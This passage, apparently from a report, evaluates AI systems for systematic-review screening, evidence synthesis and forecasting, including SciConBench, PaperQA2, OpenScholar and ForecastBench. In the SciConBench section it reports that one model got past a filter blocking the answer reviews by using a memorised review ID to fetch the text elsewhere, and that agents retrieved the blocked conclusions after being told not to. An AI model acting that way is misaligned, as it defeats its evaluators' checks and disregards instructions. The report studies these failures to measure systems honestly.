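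Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, concluded that their system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not replace one for extracting the numbers that a meta-analysis depends on.

### Following one review through several stages

Most evaluations cover only one stage, so they can't show how errors build up across stages. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models at screening and extraction, using a single review of ways to automate literature reviews. That review's search had returned 42,981 records.

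Adding explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria to the prompt improved the abstract-screening score by 28.8%. The team then chose a combination of models that had missed no eligible records in the test sample, and ran it on the 40,981 records that nobody had labelled. It kept 4,165 for people to reread, which reduced the reading by about 90%.

To see what the models had missed, the researchers checked 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two (0.4%) that were eligible. At that rate, the models missed about 147 papers, compared with the 1,819 that the whole process found. Because the estimate rests on only two papers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 530. The reference standard also counts the missed papers as correct rejections, so a later system that finds them would score lower.

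The models did much worse at extraction. The best models gave the right publication year 97% of the time, but none found more than 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that annotators had recorded. Most of what some models reported was correct, so a reader checking their output against the papers might find few errors and not notice the omissions. Missing limitations are a serious problem because reviewers need them to decide how much weight a study deserves.

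Zabaleta and Lin also ran one model, Llama 3.3 70B, through all the stages on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the abstract stage, but got every item right for only four of the 33 papers that reached extraction. A low rate is expected when several items must all be right. If six independent items were each right 70% of the time, all six would be right for about 12% of papers. These open-weight models are not the strongest available in 2026, and another language model judged the open-ended answers, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems.

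*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) found a similar pattern in better-known models. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and work, including news articles and industry reports. Claude had the highest screening accuracy at 82.8%, while the two expert reviewers agreed with each other on 92.2% of documents. GPT-5 found more of the relevant documents but also kept more irrelevant ones. All four systems did worst at interpreting documents and combining evidence from several sources.

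Access to papers can matter as much as the ability to read them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) compared six AI tools with a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. With access to a university library, the coding assistant Codex found 82 of the articles, up from 42 without it, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

Three tools then received all 102 articles and had to pick out the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in depth. They found all 18, but also chose between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written each summary of the literature, found the summaries largely accurate but short on insight. Some exaggerated how much scientists agreed or made claims that the articles didn't support.

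Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* rejects a use for which AI tools are now widely promoted. McGuire's results support that title better than the screening studies do, because a system that sorts abstracts well may still misrepresent what the papers collectively show. But one small review in meteorology isn't enough to show that no AI system can be trusted to write reviews.

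### How far to trust the evaluations

Developers usually try several prompts before settling on one. If they choose the prompt that does best on the test data and report that score, it overstates how well the prompt works. Suppose each of 20 prompts would find 90% of eligible studies in the long run. On a test with 100 eligible studies, chance moves a score by about 3 points either way. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 95%, and it will fall back to 90% on the next review.

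The usual protection is to lock the test set, keeping it unused until the prompts are final. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, looked for this safeguard in 229 studies published or posted by December 2025, which tested language models on 440 review tasks. The studies claimed that a model outperformed its comparison in 64.8% of tasks and that it was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications, in 47.5%. For 439 of the 440 tasks (99.8%), the studies did not report locking the test set before adjusting the prompts.

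Some teams may have locked their test data without saying so, and Lai and colleagues rated the risk as low in 60.6% of their assessments of the studies' methods. But readers can't tell which scores to discount. The teams were also vague about which model they had used and whether they had followed a plan written in advance, so other researchers would struggle to repeat their studies. Cao, who led the work on otto-SR, co-wrote the paper.

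Kataoka and colleagues report that their extraction system averaged 84.4% accuracy on its third outside dataset, and 96.3% after they adjusted the method. The lower figure is the better guide to how the system would do on unfamiliar papers, because they made the adjustments after seeing the first result.

In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on expert reviews of diseases such as Lassa fever and Zika, with models including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The system beat both a single prompt and an earlier review system. But the team acknowledges that it refined the screening procedure using scores from the same records, and it ran each method only once. The software also labels an extracted value "verified" if it can find the accompanying quotation in the paper. As Xue and colleagues point out, this shows that the quotation is real but not that it supports the value.

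To check for leakage through training data, Shafqat and colleagues compared results on documents published before and after the models' training cut-offs. They found no sign that earlier exposure had raised the scores. A locked test set of reviews still under way would keep the answers from both the developers and the models' training data.

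## Writing a review's conclusion without access to the review

Most people who consult a systematic review want its conclusion. A system may screen studies and extract their data well but still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Some researchers therefore give a system only the question and score the answer it writes. These tests are more direct evidence about the accuracy claim than tests of separate stages.

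### When the answer is already on the web

Suppose a tester asks a system whether the sleep remedy works and compares its answer with a published review. A system that can search the web may find the review and copy its conclusion. The conclusion may also be in the model's training data. Both are forms of leakage, which was also a risk in the MedEvidence test.

In ordinary use, a system should find the existing review, but if it does so during the test, its score no longer measures how well it weighs the studies itself. For example, a system might be right 30% of the time when it weighs the studies itself and 90% of the time when it finds a review. If it finds a review for half of the test questions, it scores 60%. On questions that nobody has reviewed, which are the ones people most need help with, it would still be right only 30% of the time.

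### How SciConBench works

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tried to close both routes. In their test, SciConBench, a language model turns the stated objectives of a Cochrane review into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% of them faithful to the objectives.

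The collection had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. For the main test, the team used only the 268 reviews published after January 2025, because the training data of every model in that comparison ended by then.

The systems could search Google, open web pages and search open-access papers. Jung and colleagues ran each system once with free access and once with a filter that removed:

- search results from Cochrane's website, or with "Cochrane" or the review's own title in the heading;
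- search results published after the review;
- web pages containing the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

They checked 150 outputs by hand. The filter had caught every copy of the reviews but let through a few indirect sources, such as news coverage. On average, about 7% of what it removed was harmless, so the systems lost a little legitimate evidence.

One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by using a review's identification number, which it had memorised, to request the text from another database. The team closed that route but acknowledges that some leaks remain. For example, an earlier version of a review may have a different title.

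### Scoring single facts

A paragraph can be partly right, so software splits the system's answer and the review's conclusion into single facts, and a language model judges each one. Factual precision measures how well the system's answer agrees with the review:

precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

Factual recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the answer contains. F1 combines the two:

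F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it found.

Suppose a review's conclusion about the sleep remedy contains five facts, and a system's answer contains ten. The review's summary supports six of the ten, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other three. The answer includes only two of the conclusion's five facts.

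precision = 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54

recall = 2 / 5 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × 0.54 × 0.40 / (0.54 + 0.40) = 0.46

### Results with the reviews blocked

The table gives average F1 for five of the eight systems in the main test. The two with "deep-research" in their names are OpenAI agents built to search the web in many steps.

| System | No tools | Free web access | Web access, reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
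| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score, and o3-deep-research lost about a third of its F1. For most systems, the filter acted on 50% to 82% of Google searches. Jung and colleagues also saw agents retrieve the Cochrane conclusion after being told not to.

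The first and last columns give the most useful comparison for the accuracy claim. With the reviews blocked, GPT-5.1 used its tools an average of 13 times per question and scored slightly lower than it did without tools. Its answers covered a little more of the reviews' conclusions but also contained more statements that the reviews didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same either way. So did four open-weight models, whose scores changed by at most 0.022, too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. Searching did little to improve these models' scores unless it found the review itself.

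Models may score 0.3 without reading anything partly because many reviews reach similar conclusions, such as that the evidence is weak and larger trials are needed.

In September 2026, the team reported results for seven newer models, with the reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These figures come from a different set of 185 reviews, published between July 2025 and September 2026. But Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on part of the first set and 0.323 on the second, which suggests the two sets are about equally hard. So GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over o3-deep-research is probably real, unless GPT-6.1 Sol had seen some of the older reviews in training, which a web filter can't prevent.

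### Where the conclusions went wrong

Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to find the source of the errors. In six, the model chose its sources badly, such as by opening older studies instead of newer and better ones. In 18, it made errors when combining what it had found. Some models turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

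Twenty logs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the result fits the MedEvidence test, in which models were given the right studies and still seldom answered "uncertain effect". Nearly every system also did worse on reviews of treatments than on other reviews, such as those of how diseases progress. Treatment reviews usually require combining effect estimates from several trials.

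In one example from a separate reading of 30 conclusions, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, designed to lower blood pressure, reduces the incidence of cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had found the evidence for an effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and of low or very low certainty.

In a less clear-cut example, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. Jung and colleagues count this as a reversed finding, but both statements could be true, because the answer describes one kind of operation and the review covers surgery more broadly. The answer would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether surgery helps.

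### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions, without blocking anything, to three services that people already use. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears with search results, AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians.

| Service | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
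|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |

The fair comparison for these scores is with systems that had free web access, so OpenEvidence did about as well as o3-deep-research at 0.508.

Long answers have more chances to go wrong, which helps explain the alarming figures in the last column. The reviews contradicted only 3.0% of OpenEvidence's facts, but at that rate an answer with 25 facts has a 53% chance of containing at least one such error. The harm depends on whether the error concerns the main finding or a detail.

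Jung and colleagues argue that, since the services had access to the reviews, their failures must come from poor synthesis, not missing information. The audit doesn't establish this, because a service with web access may still fail to find the right page. Unlike ordinary users' questions, the audit's questions also followed the reviews' formal wording and asked for a discussion of strengths, limitations and uncertainty. The audit measures answer quality, so it doesn't test the user claim, which depends on what people believe or do after reading the answers.

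### How far to trust the scores

A statement that the review doesn't mention lowers precision even if it is true. When o3-deep-research had no access to the reviews, they supported 45.0% of its statements, contradicted 6.3% and did not settle the other 48.7%. Some of the unsettled statements may be false, but others may come from sound studies or appear in the review's main text, since the judge model reads only the abstract and plain-language summary.

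In the worked example, deleting the three facts that the review doesn't mention would raise F1 from 0.46 to 0.52, even though all three might be true. This effect could be large, because o3-deep-research's answers averaged about 30 facts, while the reviews' conclusions averaged between 10 and 11.

With the reviews blocked, o3-deep-research's answers covered only 31.5% of the facts in the reviews' conclusions, and extra statements in the answers can't explain this low recall. But recall is an imperfect measure too, because it gives every fact the same weight. The software also treats calls for further research as relevant facts, so an answer can lose marks for leaving one out.

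Judging the facts is also hard. Two doctors labelled a sample and agreed on 69% of 129 facts for precision and 83% of 119 for recall. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 for precision and 0.66 for recall. A third doctor settled the disagreements. The judge model's labels matched each doctor's about as often as the two doctors' labels matched each other, so it can reasonably substitute for one doctor on a task where doctors often differ.

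Random errors largely cancel over thousands of facts, but a consistent bias does not. Jung and colleagues found that the judge could be too literal. In one case, both doctors accepted a review's findings on the common cold and a similar infection as support for a statement about acute rhinosinusitis, but the judge did not. This strictness probably makes all the scores somewhat too low. It may also exaggerate the effect of blocking the reviews, because an answer copied from a review shares its wording.

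To show what a good score looks like, Jung and colleagues submitted the conclusions of 100 reviews as if they were a system's answers. These scored 0.95, which shows that a correct answer in the review's own words scores well, but not how well experts would score if they answered the question themselves. A second team of experts might include different studies or emphasise different outcomes, and nobody knows whether its conclusion would score 0.9 or 0.5. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such human comparison. An easier substitute would be to score other published reviews of the same questions.

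### PaperQA2's "superhuman" results

Other researchers have reported much better results. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, tested PaperQA2, a system that the non-profit research lab FutureHouse built on 2024 models. They had it search for contradictions between papers, and they compared its work with human work on two other tasks.

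The first task had 248 multiple-choice questions. The answer to each was in the main text of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The human participants had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on performance. The average scores work out roughly as follows for every 100 questions:

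| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| People | 68 | 24 | 8 |

The claim of superhuman performance on this task rests on PaperQA2 giving fewer wrong answers than people did. It was right on 85% of the questions it answered, compared with 74% for people, but it did not get more questions right overall. People who are paid for right answers also have a reason to guess, unless they are penalized for wrong ones.

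Still, a tool that declines to answer when it is unsure is easier to rely on. The team wrote 101 of the questions after most of the development work, and PaperQA2's accuracy on them was not significantly different from its accuracy on the others. Few of the studies of systematic reviews took a similar precaution.

PaperQA2 has a model summarise each passage and score its relevance, and passes only the best summaries to the final step. On this task, accuracy rose as the system examined up to ten passages per question, with smaller gains up to 30. This supports the accuracy claim for finding a fact, but each question had one answer in one paper, so PaperQA2 didn't have to weigh conflicting studies.

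For the second task, PaperQA2 wrote articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts who didn't know where each statement came from checked 375 statements against their citations:

| | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citation supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Citation does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a rating of quality, because the judges compared the statements with their sources. But a statement can match its source and still be false if the source is a flawed study. Wikipedia is also a modest standard for a "superhuman" system, since the volunteers who write its articles needn't be experts on the gene.

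### OpenScholar against expert-written answers

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding comparison. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, lists up to three criticisms, and revises the draft, searching again if necessary. Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted the work.

Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions and answers in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending an average of 56 minutes on each pair. Sixteen experts, including those twelve, compared the human answers with the systems' answers, but nobody judged a question they had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 70% of the time when the system used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a small model that the team had trained. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without search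 only 32% of the time.

The judges rated organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, but not correctness, and spent about five minutes on each comparison. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions' answers and 424 for the human ones. Reading a 706-word answer and a 424-word answer at 250 words a minute takes four and a half minutes, which leaves almost no time to open a cited paper. The judges mentioned coverage most often when explaining their choices. Plausible-looking analysis could win under these conditions, although the answers may also have been accurate.

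Length alone doesn't explain the preference. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers to about 333 words, the judges preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

The team tested correctness separately on 100 computer science questions. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 57.7 out of 100, GPT-4o alone scored 45.0, and PaperQA2 scored 45.6. A language model marked the answers against key points that experts had listed, but 40% of the mark depended on general features such as length and citations. The test had no human score for comparison.

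The clearest improvement was in the references. Without search, GPT-4o invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine, while the small-model version of OpenScholar invented none.

More text didn't always improve the answers. Without further training, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with ten passages than with five, but with more than ten, its answers were less correct and its citations were worse. The trained version could handle up to 20. According to Nature Asia (2026), the OpenScholar team stresses that language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

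### Good stages and poor conclusions

otto-SR kept 97% of eligible studies and extracted 93% of data points correctly, yet the best system on SciConBench scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked. The scores measure different things, and some of the gap comes from SciConBench's strict marking. Small errors also add up. Suppose a finding depends on five trials and ten numbers from them. At otto-SR's rates, if errors are independent:

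chance of keeping all five trials = 0.967^5 = 85%

chance of getting all ten numbers right = 0.931^10 = 49%

A model must then draw the right conclusion. If it matches the reviewers 62% of the time, like the best model in MedEvidence, the chance that it gets every step right is about 26%. The chance that it reaches the right conclusion is higher, because one missing trial or wrong number often leaves the conclusion unchanged. But even with perfect screening and extraction, it would match the reviewers only 62% of the time.

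Tests of single stages also leave many decisions to people. otto-SR's users ran the database searches, and which studies were eligible and what to extract had already been settled in the published reviews. A system on SciConBench starts with only the question and has to decide what counts as relevant evidence. In some of the 20 logs, the model used studies outside the scope of the question.

The agents on SciConBench also read very little. With the reviews blocked, o3-deep-research opened about eight web pages per question, whereas the bronchiolitis reviewers read 520 full papers. A smaller model summarised each page before the agent read it, and summaries often leave out the limits of a finding. SciConBench therefore shows how well these agents answer after a short search. To test what a model could conclude after reading the whole literature, researchers would have to run a full review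 system such as otto-SR on the same questions, with the reviews blocked, and score its conclusions alongside those of a second team of experts.

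## Predictions checked against later results

A system scored against published reviews loses marks wherever it is right and the reviewers are wrong. Predictions avoid this problem because they are scored against what happens. If a system gives a drug trial a 20% chance of success, anyone can compare that forecast with the result when the trial ends, even if they know less than the system. The scores could therefore show that a system is better than every human forecaster. These tests address the accuracy claim, but they cannot show whether reading more helps unless the tester varies how much the system reads.

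### What forecasts can and can't measure

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden argues for testing how well AI systems work out what is true, partly through forecasts. A long record of right and wrong answers to real questions would help people decide how far to trust a system. Forecasts can also take little effort to produce and mark. One model could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another could answer them, and a third could mark the answers against the paper.

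Checking predictions against later results works less well over longer periods. Finnveden expects to have no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, and suggests learning which kinds of argument work over one to twelve months and using those for longer forecasts. But a kind of argument that works over six months may fail over twenty years, and nobody could find that out quickly.

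Other questions have no outcome to check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the example of judging whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or only satisfies the reader. People are poor judges of this, so training a system on their reactions could produce analysis that only looks plausible. A system with a good forecasting record could still have this fault.

Questions about treatments fall in between. A forecaster can predict the result of the next large trial of the sleep remedy, but no event conclusively settles whether the remedy works.

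### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, defines as:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

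Let q be the best probability that anyone could have given at the time. The average score for saying p is then:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If q is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. Better use of the evidence can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from chance.

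A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% for every event | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% for 20 events, of which 18 happen; 15% for the other 80, of which 12 happen | Yes | 0.12 |
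| Cara | 100% for Ben's 20 events; 0% for the other 80 | No | 0.14 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. Cara sorts the events as well as Ben does but loses marks for claiming certainty. The MedEvidence models were similarly overconfident.

### Predicting what a study found

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments. Its benchmark, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result (for instance, from "decreases" to "increases") but not the background or methods. The task is to pick the original.

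The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice, without asking the model for an answer. The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Guessing would score 50%. Restricting the human answers to the fifth with the highest self-rated expertise on each abstract raised the human average only to 66.2%.

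Luo and colleagues tested for leakage with a standard statistical check for memorised text, which flagged the Gettysburg Address but not the BrainBench abstracts. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Finally, the team trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not include the test items, and it still beat the experts.

The models did much worse when they received only the altered passages, so they must also have used the background and methods. But they may not have used them as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners.

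A pattern that predicts results is still useful, but BrainBench scores a model on identifying the result a journal published, whether or not that result is true. If journals prefer certain kinds of result, a model could score well by learning that preference. Asking models to predict which findings another team can replicate would better test whether they can judge evidence.

Luo and colleagues also call the models calibrated, because they were right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger. This is weaker than calibration as defined above, since the models gave no probabilities that could turn out too high or too low. The size of the difference would still help a scientist decide which predictions to take seriously. Abstracts that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for the others (an average rank correlation of 0.75), but difficulty for models was only weakly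 correlated with difficulty for people (0.15). A person working with a model may therefore catch errors that a second model would share.

### Matching the best human forecasters

Most forecasting tests ask about public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The test uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which rules out leakage (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Half of the 500 questions in each round come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

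In 2024 the models were clearly behind. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the Brier scores from that time:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, given the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model without it | 0.136 |

By July 2026 the gap between AI models and superforecasters had largely closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and neither did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

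This doesn't prove that the systems are equally good, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and newer systems answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human score set two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

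A tournament in which both sides answer the same questions avoids that problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* then compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems, or bots, on 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't affect the choice, and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

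For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome / probability the professionals gave to it)

The bots' average score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. On a single question, a score of −20.03 would mean the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 would mean about 1% less. The 95% interval for the latest score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be better. If the true gap is 1.25 points, it would take roughly 830 similar questions to exclude zero from the interval. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

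In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But a season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters. If 20 leading entrants were equally skilled and half were AI systems, AI systems would take the top two places 24% of the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

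A bot's rank also depends on which human opponents it is compared with. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simpler bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

These results support the accuracy claim more strongly than any test of evidence reviews so far, but only for a particular kind of question. Decisions often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut police funding. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the patient would do with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about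 a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

### Searches, easy questions and copied prices

Waiting for events takes time, so developers often test systems on questions that already have answers. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, claims that its system matches superforecasters, based partly on 498 questions from an earlier ForecastBench study. But a system that searches the web may find the outcome. Finnveden warns that an article dated before an election may have been updated after it. One research team limited its system to a few websites with dependable dates, which kept it from using most of the web.

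Easy questions can also make forecasters look better than they are. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", so someone who knew this rate and always answered 33% would score 0.22 without reading anything. On near-certain questions, good and bad forecasters get almost the same score. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecast of 3% scores 0.029 on average and a forecast of 10% scores 0.034.

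Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who used the benchmark's public data, also investigated whether its scores reward copying. The questions come with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant can simply repeat it. ForecastBench now reports scores on the Brier Index:

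Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that copying the given price would score 70.9. After adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Dominus then compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is slightly more accurate than the one the entrants had received. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 sets were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Dominus defends testing these two separately because others had already singled them out.

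Copying the market price therefore doesn't fully explain the top scores, but it may explain much of weaker systems' scores. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since two forecasters can reach the same number independently. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

### Does reading more improve predictions?

A system may forecast well because it draws on more text, reasons better or has access to the crowd's forecasts. To find out which, researchers have to vary one of these and hold the others constant.

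Luo and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of reading more than any person could. They gave a model, Mistral 7B, extra training on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 neuroscience journals. A person reading 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 31 years to read that much, assuming three words to every four tokens. The extra training improved the model's BrainBench score by 3%. This supports the accuracy claim, but the gain is small for so much reading, and some of it may come from learning how neuroscientists write abstracts. The team leaves open how training on a related field, such as psychology, would have affected the score.

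Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but different search arrangements, including one with no research. The two best arrangements averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points, where zero is the tournament average. The second, which used a news service called AskNews, scored higher than the arrangement with no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

Current news probably helps predict current events, so the test may have been too small to detect the benefit, or DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model, may have used the news badly. Because the bots were given the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. The experiment also mainly compared different search services, rather than testing whether a bot predicts better with many more articles.

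Adding the market price had a much larger effect. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus finds that the median Brier Index was 51.5 without it, little better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs. It summarizes what many traders have read and thought, so one well-chosen piece of evidence can help more than many articles. Even with the price, these models scored below the 70.9 they would have gotten by copying it.

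More reasoning helped more consistently than different searches did. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning raised the average score from 4.56 to 11.3. If reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, although the pairs aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. This is some of the best evidence that more reasoning can lead to better conclusions on questions without a fixed method.

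Adding more bots to a team soon stopped helping. Against the professionals, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, partly because each new member was weaker than the last. Shared errors, as in the voting experiments described earlier, would also limit what extra bots can add.

People who build these systems tend to credit research for their performance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week, and calls this AI's main advantage. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. Bot makers surveyed by Metaculus also described research quality as a bottleneck, but none of the 33 features the survey examined was significantly linked to performance after correction for multiple tests.

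A direct test would give one model 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents about each of several hundred unresolved questions, while keeping the amount of reasoning the same and removing any crowd forecasts. If the Brier score kept improving beyond the number of documents a person could read in the time available, the further gain would come from reading more than a person can.

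## Errors, contradictions and proofs that can be checked one by one

If a model reports that two papers contradict each other, or that an equation has the wrong sign, a person can check straight away, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the event happens. People can therefore verify each result of a search that is too large for anyone to do. No biologist can compare every claim in a paper with the whole literature, but most could compare two conflicting passages in a few minutes. Such searches test the volume claim and part of the accuracy claim, because the system has to process a lot of text and its finds have to be real.

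Checking each error a system reports gives its precision, the share of reported errors that are real. It doesn't give its recall, the share of all real errors that the system found, because nobody knows how many it missed. To estimate recall, testers have to plant errors themselves or recheck a sample of what the system passed as sound.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a system checks 10,000 claims. It flags 80% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the sound ones. How far to trust a flag depends on how many claims were wrong to begin with:

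| Wrong claims among 10,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% |

If 100 of the 10,000 claims are wrong, about six out of seven flags are false alarms. The system can still save work if someone checks the flags, because checking all 575 at ten minutes each would take 96 hours, while checking every claim would take 1,667. But a reader who believed every flag would think there were 575 errors instead of 100.

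### Contradictions between papers

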